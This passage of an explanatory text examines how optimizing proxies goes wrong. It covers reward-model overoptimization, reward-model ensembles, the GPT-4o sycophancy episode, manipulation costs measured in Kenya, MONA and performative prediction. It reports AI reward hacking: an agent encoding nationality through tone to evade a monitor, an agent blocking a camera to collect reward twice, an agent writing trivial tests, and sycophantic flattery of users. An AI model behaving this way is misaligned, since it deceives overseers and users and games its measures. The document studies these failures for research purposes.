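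The estimated three-year benefit of the two policies is $4–5 million, the sum of $1.7 million from the first experiment and $2.8 million from the second. Both figures are projections from the index, not measurements of realized three-year revenue. If the index overvalues subscribers retained by a discount, that error affects both the choice of policy and the estimate of its benefit.

### Strong pressure and the gold reward model

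Developers who train language models optimize far harder than a newspaper choosing between two prices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that a learned reward has to be reliable for the kinds of answers that optimization will produce, as well as for those people have already rated.

Gao and colleagues made such tests easy to run by using a gold reward model's scores in place of the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had compared.

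The gold score rose and then fell under reinforcement learning as well as under best-of-*n* selection. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points as the language model moves away from its starting behaviour. In their experiments the penalty worked like stopping early, because at any given distance from the start the gold score was the same with or without it.

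These models are small by current standards, and the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. Researchers still use the set-up because it lets them compare remedies under the same optimization pressure. One remedy is to replace the single proxy with several.

### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Its members all estimate the same quantity, unlike the surrogates in an index. The hope is that when one member overrates an answer, the others will score it lower.

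Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five against a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The members learned from identical data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They tried three ways to combine the scores:

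- the average;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the five scores.

For best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The gold score fell when the optimizer used the average score and the labels were noisy, but never when it used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty.

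The decline was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement both made it smaller, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance dropped significantly. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five ensemble members.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied how much the ensemble members differed. They trained five language models of the same kind from scratch, then made five reward models from each. Members of a *finetune ensemble* are all made from the same language model, while members of a *pretrain ensemble* are each made from a different one.

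All these reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. They disagreed much more on answers that had been optimized against one of them, especially if they had been pretrained separately. This makes pretrain ensembles more useful than finetune ensembles. In one best-of-*n* summarization test, a larger reward model preferred the optimized summaries to the unoptimized ones 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% when a finetune ensemble did, and 90% when a pretrain ensemble did.

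Yet reinforcement learning found answers that every member of the ensemble overrated, so the ensemble overrated them too. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and increased the amount of text copied from the original. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

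Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ in useful ways when answers are close in quality, but that the models extrapolate in the same way when answers are far from their training data. Strong optimization moves answers far from that data.

The choice of judge may also explain part of the difference between the two studies, because a judge that shares the ensemble's errors will miss them. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the results with a large reward model trained on the same human data as the ensembles, and again with a language model not trained on those data. The language model's scores showed more cases where optimization had made answers worse.

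*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) extends this to models from different developers. It describes training a language model to solve school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. The reward came from four evaluators, the model itself and three others from separate model families, which each estimated the probability that a solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, much as happened with one evaluator. The model had found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

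The ground truth here was the known answer to each problem, which is more reliable than a gold model's score but, unlike a distant outcome, was available immediately. In another experiment, where the model evaluated itself, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the problems. This small amount of outside information largely prevented the collapse and was more effective than adding three evaluators.

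### Why shared errors set the limit

Suppose that each of *k* signals equals the true value plus an error. Every error has variance *v*, and any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *k*². There are *k* variances of size *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of size *rv*, so

variance of the average = [*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*]/*k*² = *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*.

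This equals *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v*/*k*. Adding signals shrinks only the second term. With *r* = 0.5, the average of five signals has an error variance of 0.6*v*, and no number of signals can bring it below 0.5*v*. Two signals with unrelated errors are enough to reach 0.5*v*. Looking for a signal with different faults is usually better than adding more signals of the same kind.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to optimization. If an optimizer keeps the best-scoring of *K* candidates and the errors are roughly normal, the average score overstates the winner's true value by at most about √(2*V* log *K*), where *V* is the variance of the average error. The table applies this to signals with a correlation of 0.5, in units of one signal's standard deviation:

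| Signals averaged | Error variance | Limit with 100 candidates | Limit with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00*v* | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 0.60*v* | 2.35 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 0.53*v* | 2.20 | 3.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.50*v* | 2.15 | 3.03 |

Averaging infinitely many signals gives the same limit for 10,000 candidates as one signal gives for 100. Averaging therefore helps, but a stronger optimizer can erase the gain.

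When an optimizer selects the candidate with the highest average signal, most of the overstatement comes from errors that the signals share. Each signal's error has a part common to all the signals, with variance *rv*, and a part of its own. With *r* = 0.5, the shared part makes up half of the error variance for a single signal, but 0.5/0.6 = 83% for the average of five, because the individual parts largely cancel out. In the notification example, day-7 opens, taps and session counts would all overrate the notification, so a team that averaged them would still choose it.

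*r* describes ordinary candidates, so the formula is too optimistic if all the signals go wrong together on unusual ones, as the reward models did with lists. The formula alone also can't explain why the true outcome falls. That requires something worse than independent noise, such as a feature that raises every score and lowers the true value.

Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges from several model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true number of independent judges may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four share.

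Disagreement between the signals can't reveal an error they all share. If five signals all read 3, the true value may be 3 with no error, or 0 with a shared error of 3. The readings are identical in both cases, so no calculation can tell the cases apart without outside information, such as a known answer or an observed outcome.

### Averaging or taking the lowest score

The lowest score protects against an error in one signal, because an answer must do well on every signal to win. This invented example shows what it can and cannot do:

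| Answer | True value | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overrated by one signal | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Overrated by all signals | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Good, but underrated by one signal | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

Averaging the scores selects the worse of the first two answers, while taking the lowest score selects the better one. Both methods rank the third answer above the first because the third answer's five scores are equally inflated, so the lowest is as inflated as the average. Taking the lowest score is overly cautious for the last answer, which it ranks below the ordinary one.

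Experiments do not clearly favour either the average or the lowest score. The lowest score did better in Coste and colleagues' best-of-*n* test with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse overall and that the average was usually the best method or close to it, although the lowest score did slightly better with smaller reward models on one summarization task. Afrin and Shihab tested several ways of using five judges to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. The average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the lowest score for 13 and the best single judge for 9. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the test was very unlikely to detect a modest difference between methods.

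In the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed, the model found wrong answers that scored well even though the reward was already close to a lowest score. The reward averaged the logarithms of the four evaluators' probabilities, so a single very low probability sharply reduced an answer's score. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.16.

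Taking the lowest score also requires all the scores to be on the same scale. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only which of two answers is better, so one model's scores for a question may all be 5 points higher than another's. Eisenstein and colleagues had to adjust the training to remove these differences. For a surrogate index, the analyst would first have to use clicks, surveys and episodes watched to make separate predictions of the target outcome.

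The choice between using the lowest score and the average should depend on which errors are likely. The lowest score makes sense if the signals fail separately and a bad choice is much worse than a missed opportunity. If most of the error is random noise in each signal, the average uses more of the information. Neither method helps with an error that the signals share.

### When an added signal made things worse

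The ensemble experiments combine signals of similar quality, but developers of commercial chatbots combine signals of different kinds, where the weight given to each signal matters as much as its errors. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

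According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

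Adding an informative signal can still make a worse answer score highest. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings probably track quality across ordinary answers, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer's combined score is higher by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. At 50%, the flattering answer's score is higher by 0.5. The two answers tie at 40%, and above that weight optimization favors the flattering one.

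Even without such a conflict, averaging in a noisy signal can give a less accurate result than using the better signal alone. If one signal has an error variance of 1 and another has an unrelated error with a variance of 4, their equal-weight average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Weights of 80% and 20% would reduce it to 0.8. Fitting the weights to outcomes, as a surrogate index does, avoids this problem for actions like those in the past data, but it doesn't guarantee good weights for the unusual actions that an optimizer may find.

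Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomized test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor check on a model trained partly to please users, because the same preference for agreeable answers could raise both the training signal and the test result.

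The case is weaker evidence of what caused the change than an experiment would be. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company published no comparison with and without the ratings signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which takes much longer to measure than a thumbs-up.

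## Signals that are hard to influence except through the outcome

The thumbs-up rating in ChatGPT was a poor target because a model could raise it just by being agreeable. But a signal that an optimizer can't influence at all wouldn't work either, because nobody could use it to tell which changes to the model were improvements. Users' dates of birth, for example, stay the same however a chatbot is changed.

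The signal should respond when an action changes the target outcome or one of its causes, and it should be hard to move in any other way. The signal's *manipulation cost* is the effort or resources an optimizer must use to move it without improving the outcome.

A signal that mediates the outcome can still be easy to change without improving the outcome. If an insurer pays a clinic for low blood-pressure readings, the clinic can treat its patients, or a nurse can write down a lower number. A monitor that sends readings straight to the insurer makes them harder to falsify without making it harder to treat patients.

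### How much an optimizer will inflate a signal

Suppose the clinic gains *b* for each unit by which its readings improve, and faking an improvement of *m* units costs *cm*²/2. The square means that each further unit is harder to fake than the last. The clinic keeps faking until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when *cm* = *b*, so

*m* = *b*/*c*.

With *b* = 1, the clinic fakes 0.5 units if *c* = 2 and 0.05 units if *c* = 20.

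The same model applies to real improvement. If *e* units of it cost *ke*²/2, the clinic produces *e* = *b*/*k* units. With *k* = 2, the clinic produces 0.5 units, and half of the total improvement in readings is fake when *c* = 2, but only one eleventh when *c* = 20. In general the fake share is *k*/(*c* + *k*), which depends only on the cost of manipulation relative to the cost of improving the outcome.

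Faking doesn't distort comparisons if it is equally hard for everyone. When every clinic has *c* = 2, every reading is 0.5 units too good, and the insurer can subtract 0.5. But if half the clinics have *c* = 2, the other half have *c* = 20, and the insurer can't tell them apart, it can only subtract the average error of 0.275. It then overrates the first half by 0.225 and underrates the second half by the same amount.

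*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how gaming makes a signal less informative. According to the summary in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), a high signal may come from someone with the desired trait or someone good at gaming, and unobserved differences in how easily people can game the signal make the two hard to tell apart.

#### Why the signal should get less weight

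Björkegren and colleagues credit Frankel and Kartik with the remedy of making decisions depend less on the signal. To see how much less, suppose a lender uses a signal to predict borrowers' ability to repay. Ability to repay has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the signal would equal it if nobody cheated. The prediction is the signal times a weight *w*, minus a constant that corrects for the average amount by which borrowers inflate the signal. Each point of the prediction is worth 4 to a borrower, so *b* = 4*w*. Half the borrowers have *c* = 2 and half have *c* = 20, regardless of their ability to repay.

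Borrowers inflate the signal by 2*w* or 0.2*w*, which is 0.9*w* above or below the average. The lender multiplies this error by *w* again when making the prediction. The average squared error is therefore

(1 − *w*)² + 0.81*w*⁴.

| Weight on the signal | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
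| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A weight of 0.62 cuts the error by about two thirds compared with full weight. The gaming error falls so quickly because a lower weight gives borrowers less reason to cheat and reduces the damage when they do.

The lender also has to stick to the weight of 0.62. An ordinary regression on the data that borrowers produce under that weight would give a weight of about 0.76. Switching to 0.76 would fit that data better, but borrowers would then cheat more and the total error would rise.

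Trusting a signal too little is also harmful. In an experiment on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* found that managers underused the information in prices when some traders were manipulating those prices. Suspecting manipulation led managers to make worse decisions even when there was none.

Gaming is occasionally informative. If the people a lender wants to reach find a behaviour easier to fake than other applicants do, faking it is evidence in an applicant's favour, and the behaviour may deserve more weight.

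### Cost, secrecy and incentive

In the formula *m* = *b*/*c*, choosing a signal that is hard to fake raises *c*. Keeping the rule secret doesn't change *c*, but it prevents people from knowing *b* for each behaviour. A third approach makes *b* zero by ensuring that the optimizer gains nothing from moving the signal.

Secrecy is the easiest of these to use and the least dependable. Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere base small loans on how applicants use their phones and keep their formulas secret. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months working out one lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data-protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

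Uncertainty about the payoff doesn't necessarily deter people either. Unless they dislike risk, people who guess that a text is worth between 0 and 2 cents, with an average of 1, will on average send as many extra texts as people who know it is worth 1 cent.

### A field experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured manipulation costs directly and tested whether accounting for them improves decisions. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Each week the app offered them a challenge with a cash reward.

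#### Estimating the costs

The method has three steps:

1. In control weeks, the reward did not depend on behaviour, so the app recorded how each person normally used their phone.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
3. The researchers compared the two. Since *m* = *b*/*c*, the cost *c* is the payment per unit divided by the change in behaviour.

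The last column below applies the formula to a payment of one cent per unit, for a person without advanced technical skills.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost *c* | Change per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
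| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

Texts are cheap to send, so people could easily inflate the number they sent. Behaviours that need another person's cooperation were mostly harder to manipulate, and so were complicated statistics, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day. The percentage of time spent within half a kilometre of the study office was the hardest to manipulate.

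The largest cost estimates need some caution. Costs depend on the unit, so the cost of adding a second to average call length isn't comparable with the cost of one more text. The estimation method also pushes costs upwards where the data are weak, so an enormous cost may only mean that participants didn't respond detectably. The researchers separately asked people outside the study to guess how Kenyans would respond to such payments. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) quotes one respondent who would phone a friend and leave the line open all day, which would make average call length very easy to inflate. A measured cost reflects the tricks that participants used, so it may overstate the cost for someone who knows a cheaper one.

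#### Testing the rules

The researchers then built two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviours, to predict traits such as income, intelligence-test performance and marital status. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted the trait in control weeks. The robust rule used weights chosen to predict best after people had responded to them.

For income, the standard rule used texts sent, texts received and calls made. The robust rule dropped texts received, gave texts sent just over a quarter of their original weight and added evening texts, which are slightly harder to inflate. It kept most of the weight on calls.

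The app then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some people were told only this, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn them. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference, across all the traits tested, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them based on their actual traits.

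| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule while disclosing the formula would limit the increase to 9.3%, also measured against the hidden standard rule. Compared with its own hidden version, the robust rule's error rose by about 11%.

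These figures have changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 version gave 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one. The 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight), gave 17% and 6%. The robust rule did better in each version, but the exact percentage in any such estimate means little.

The advantage of $0.51 under disclosure is statistically significant across all traits together (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, it is $0.19 and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495). The researchers chose traits partly because the two rules differed on them, so the advantage may be larger than in a typical application. Phone use also predicted these traits weakly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or test performance.

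The cost model correctly identified the robust rule as safer but overestimated its benefit about sevenfold. It predicted errors of $4.02 for the robust rule, which was about right, and $7.78 for the standard rule under disclosure, which was far too high.

Still, the experiment supports Frankel and Kartik's account of where the damage comes from. When Björkegren and colleagues removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from the model, it predicted the disclosed rules' errors no better than a model in which nobody games. Most of the correction's benefit came from allowing for some people gaming more than others.

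Hiding the formula worked over these short periods. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid when the formula was hidden, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Participants had a week at a time to experiment and much less to gain than the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, who had months.

A simpler defence is to drop every easily faked behaviour, but this loses information. The robust rule did better in simulations for income and intelligence because it could still use a little of that information. Another shortcut is to ask people how easy each behaviour would be to fake. The guesses of 171 respondents correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, using these guesses still gave about four fifths of the improvement that measured costs gave for the income rule, but no improvement for the intelligence rule.

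Unusually, the experiment gave real people real incentives to work against a rule. But the researchers had measured people's traits at the start, and nobody becomes a high earner by making more calls, so every response to the reward was gaming. The experiment tested only half of the requirement, because it provides no evidence on whether making a signal hard to manipulate steers effort towards improving the outcome. It belongs to the second grade of evidence, and the traits it used as the truth were available immediately.

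### Training an AI system one step at a time

Removing the incentive is difficult with people, who usually care about the decision. Developers have more control over an AI system, because they choose what its training rewards.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the system in training) takes a series of steps and receives rewards along the way. Training ordinarily reinforces a step according to its own reward plus all the later ones, often with a discount:

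*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

An early step that corrupts a later measurement therefore gets credit for the inflated reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They work at Google DeepMind, and their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts the link between a step and later rewards:

1. The agent takes a step.
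2. An overseer, which may be a person or a reward model, rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must not see what the step leads to.
3. Training reinforces the step according to this rating and any immediate reward. Later rewards count for nothing.
4. The agent takes the next step, and the process repeats.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer approves of their early steps. Suppose a programming agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them:

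| Tests (all figures invented) | Rating of the tests | Later reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because any code will pass them, whereas MONA favours thorough tests because it compares only the ratings. In the earlier formula, the agent's gain *b* from influencing the later reward is now zero, so the amount of manipulation *b*/*c* is also zero, however easy manipulation is. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a version of this, showing that when a MONA agent takes a step, it has an incentive to control the current reward and rating but not later ones.

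#### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings that they designed to make cheating possible. In each, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same feedback and differed only in the span of rewards that training counted.

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and code for programming problems, much as in the invented example. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training led to simple tests, high rewards and code that did badly on a separate set of good tests, while MONA led to lower rewards but better code.

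In a loan application task, the same model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the agent warned of an extremely low margin. Its decisions scored higher than is possible without nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

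In a simple grid world, the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

The researchers also used the grid world to simulate an overseer with poor foresight by adding noise to the ratings. With accurate ratings, an agent that looked only one step ahead completed the task. As the noise increased, the agent had to count rewards further ahead to perform well, but doing so also makes blocking the camera worthwhile. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. However, a developer would have to find that horizon, and in a real task it may be impossible to see the cheating that shows a horizon is too long.

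These results are also second-grade evidence. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers could measure the true outcome immediately. The results show that the mechanism works where the hack is known, but a long project offers many more ways to cheat and is harder to rate step by step.

#### Why the overseer must not look ahead

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the ratings in the loan task by checking what each step led to. They had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each rewritten application, and used the quality of the copy's decision as the rating. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, this time to influence the fixed copy.

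Farquhar and colleagues regard their result as a warning against methods like the hindsight ratings in *RLHS*, which base a chatbot's reward on simulated consequences. The two approaches guard against different failures. Hindsight helps when a single answer looks better than it is, which MONA does not address. But it also rewards the agent for whatever its answer causes later, including effects that corrupt the measurement. Which danger is greater probably depends on how easily the agent's output can affect the later judgement without the overseer noticing.

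#### The price, and what remains unprotected

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good plan that its overseer can't recognize as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert observers at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. An overseer rating it in advance would probably have discouraged it. Go has a perfectly defined winner, so using MONA there would have weakened play for no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring.

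MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. It could also win approval by misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately and combining MONA with other oversight methods.

Another criticism comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020, before MONA was developed, that a model trained on short-term rewards might still learn to pursue its own longer-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes a training incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that none appears. Developers could also restore the incentive by accident. If they train twenty MONA agents and release the one with the best measured long-run results, they are selecting on the rewards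 that training ignored.

The overseer's foresight has in effect become the proxy, and the agent optimizes it at every step, so these ratings can fail in all the ways a reward model can under strong optimization. MONA replaces a signal that the agent can corrupt over many steps with one that it can corrupt only in the step being rated, which is an improvement if people are good at judging single steps. But a small change in the ratings can remove this protection. In the table's invented example, the MONA agent would have learned to write the trivial tests if the overseer had rated them at 0.95 instead of 0.8.

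### Would a more capable optimizer lower every cost?

Signals that are hard to fake now may become easier to fake as optimizers improve. In the lender's example, suppose better tools make gaming ten times easier for every borrower. If the lender keeps the weight of 0.62, its error rises from 0.26 to about 12, even after it corrects for the new average, compared with an error of 1 if it ignored the signal. The best weight is now about 0.17, which gives an error of 0.76, so the signal has lost most of its value.

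The conclusion is different when the optimizer can also improve the outcome. In the clinic example with *c* = 20 and *k* = 2, one eleventh of the measured improvement is fake. If a more capable clinic can both treat patients and fake readings with a tenth of the effort, the fake share stays at one eleventh, and patients gain ten times as much. The objection therefore depends on capability reducing the effort of deception faster than the effort of real improvement. This seems likely for signals that rest on somebody's impression, since flattering a rater takes less effort than solving the rater's problem. It is less likely for a signal such as loan repayment.

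The Kenya experiment offers limited evidence about how these signals would hold up against more capable optimizers. People who called themselves technically skilled found gaming about 9% easier, and people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Greater ability seemed to make every signal easier to game by roughly the same factor. If that pattern continued, hard signals would remain harder to game than easy ones, but all of them would become easier. A twofold range among people in one city is a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of an optimizer far more capable than any of them.

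The loan-application task is more worrying because the agent was no more capable than its monitor, as both were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Training alone taught the agent to convey nationality in a way the monitor missed, so strong optimization can find an easy way to evade a monitor even when it is as capable as the agent.

Some costs don't depend on the optimizer's skill. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating manipulation costs from market prices where possible, since people have to pay to send more texts. A price limits gaming only until the optimizer finds a way around it, such as the respondent's open phone line, or until the reward grows. A loan worth a hundred times as much justifies inflating the signal a hundred times as much at the same cost.

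Removing the incentive avoids this problem for later rewards, but a MONA agent still gains from a higher rating at each step. A more capable agent may be better at making a bad step look good. Smaller steps help only while the overseer can still judge them.

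## Recalibrating the signal against realized outcomes

A lender that has measured how hard its signals are to fake has to measure again when borrowers find a cheaper trick. The weights in a surrogate index and the scores of a reward model go out of date in the same way, because analysts fit them to behaviour from before the optimizer got to work. Recalibration updates them in a loop:

1. Estimate how the proxy relates to the target outcome.
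2. Choose the actions with the best predicted outcomes.
3. Wait for the real outcomes of those actions.
4. Add them to the data and go back to step 1.

In the notification example, the forecast for day-60 activity was 32%, but the actual figure was 19%. A team that waited until day 60 would see the error and could then give less weight to day-7 visits that follow a notification. The main attraction of recalibration is that the team wouldn't have needed to foresee the problem.

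### How many decisions go unchecked

Suppose the target outcome takes 26 weeks to appear and a team updates its product every week. The first update ships in week 0, and its outcome arrives in week 26. By then the team has shipped 26 updates without checking any of them. The number depends only on the delay and the time between updates:

| Delay before the outcome | Time between updates | Updates shipped before the first check |
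|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1 week | 9 |
| 26 weeks | 1 week | 26 |
| 26 weeks | 1 day | 182 |
| 9 years | 1 year | 9 |

If a team starts a new group of users every week and follows each group for 26 weeks, it gets 79 readings in two years, compared with 4 if each group starts only after the previous one finishes. But the first reading still arrives in week 26, and every reading reflects a decision made 26 weeks earlier. If the team corrects the proxy in response to the first reading, it learns whether the correction worked in week 52, so it can complete only three such rounds in two years.

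The delay can also cause overcorrection. Suppose the first group shows that the proxy overrates outcomes by 10 points, and the team subtracts 10. For the rest of that half-year, each new group shows the same 10-point error, because the team chose those actions before making the correction. If the team subtracted another 10 every week, it would have subtracted 260 points by the time it saw the outcome of the first corrected decision. To avoid this, the team has to record which version of the proxy selected each action and compare the outcome with that version's forecast.

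Checking at 13 weeks instead of 26 would halve the number of unchecked updates. But the 13-week result is itself a proxy, so the team would be recalibrating one proxy against another.

### Why some actions have to stay random

If the team sends the notification to everyone and day-60 activity falls from 22% to 19%, a rival app could have caused the fall. If the team withholds the notification from 50,000 randomly chosen users, the rival app affects both groups, and the gap between them estimates the notification's effect with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

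A single held-back group is less useful after 26 updates because it shows only their combined effect. The team has to vary individual actions at random to find out which updates helped and how much the distant outcome changes when the proxy rises by one point.

Some of that variation should go to actions with poor forecasts. The team tries overrated actions and sees them disappoint, but it doesn't try underrated ones, so no outcome corrects their forecasts. A team that had learned to value early time spent would have rejected Facebook's switch to sending only relevant notifications and never seen the later gain.

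Exploration lowers the average outcome, though the loss may be small. Giving a tenth of users an action that turns out 1 point worse lowers the average by 0.1 points. *The Boston Globe* accepted a similar loss when it added randomness to its learned discount policy in the second experiment.

### Retraining when people respond to the model

Some predictions change the thing they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies the effects of repeatedly retraining a model on data that respond to it. This response can happen without anyone trying to game the model. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system recommends the fastest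 road out of a concert, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once people have responded to the model. Retraining picks the model that would have had the lowest average loss ℓ (a measure of error) on the latest data:

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>).

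Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles down if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data move when the model changes by one unit;
- β is the *smoothness*, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change;
- γ is the *strong convexity*, the least sharply that the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

The condition is that the data must not change too much in response to the model, relative to how firmly they determine the best model. Each retraining moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the one before. If that ratio is 0.5 and the first change has size 8, the next ones are at most 4, 2 and 1, and the model approaches a fixed point. If the ratio is 1 or more, the model may never settle.

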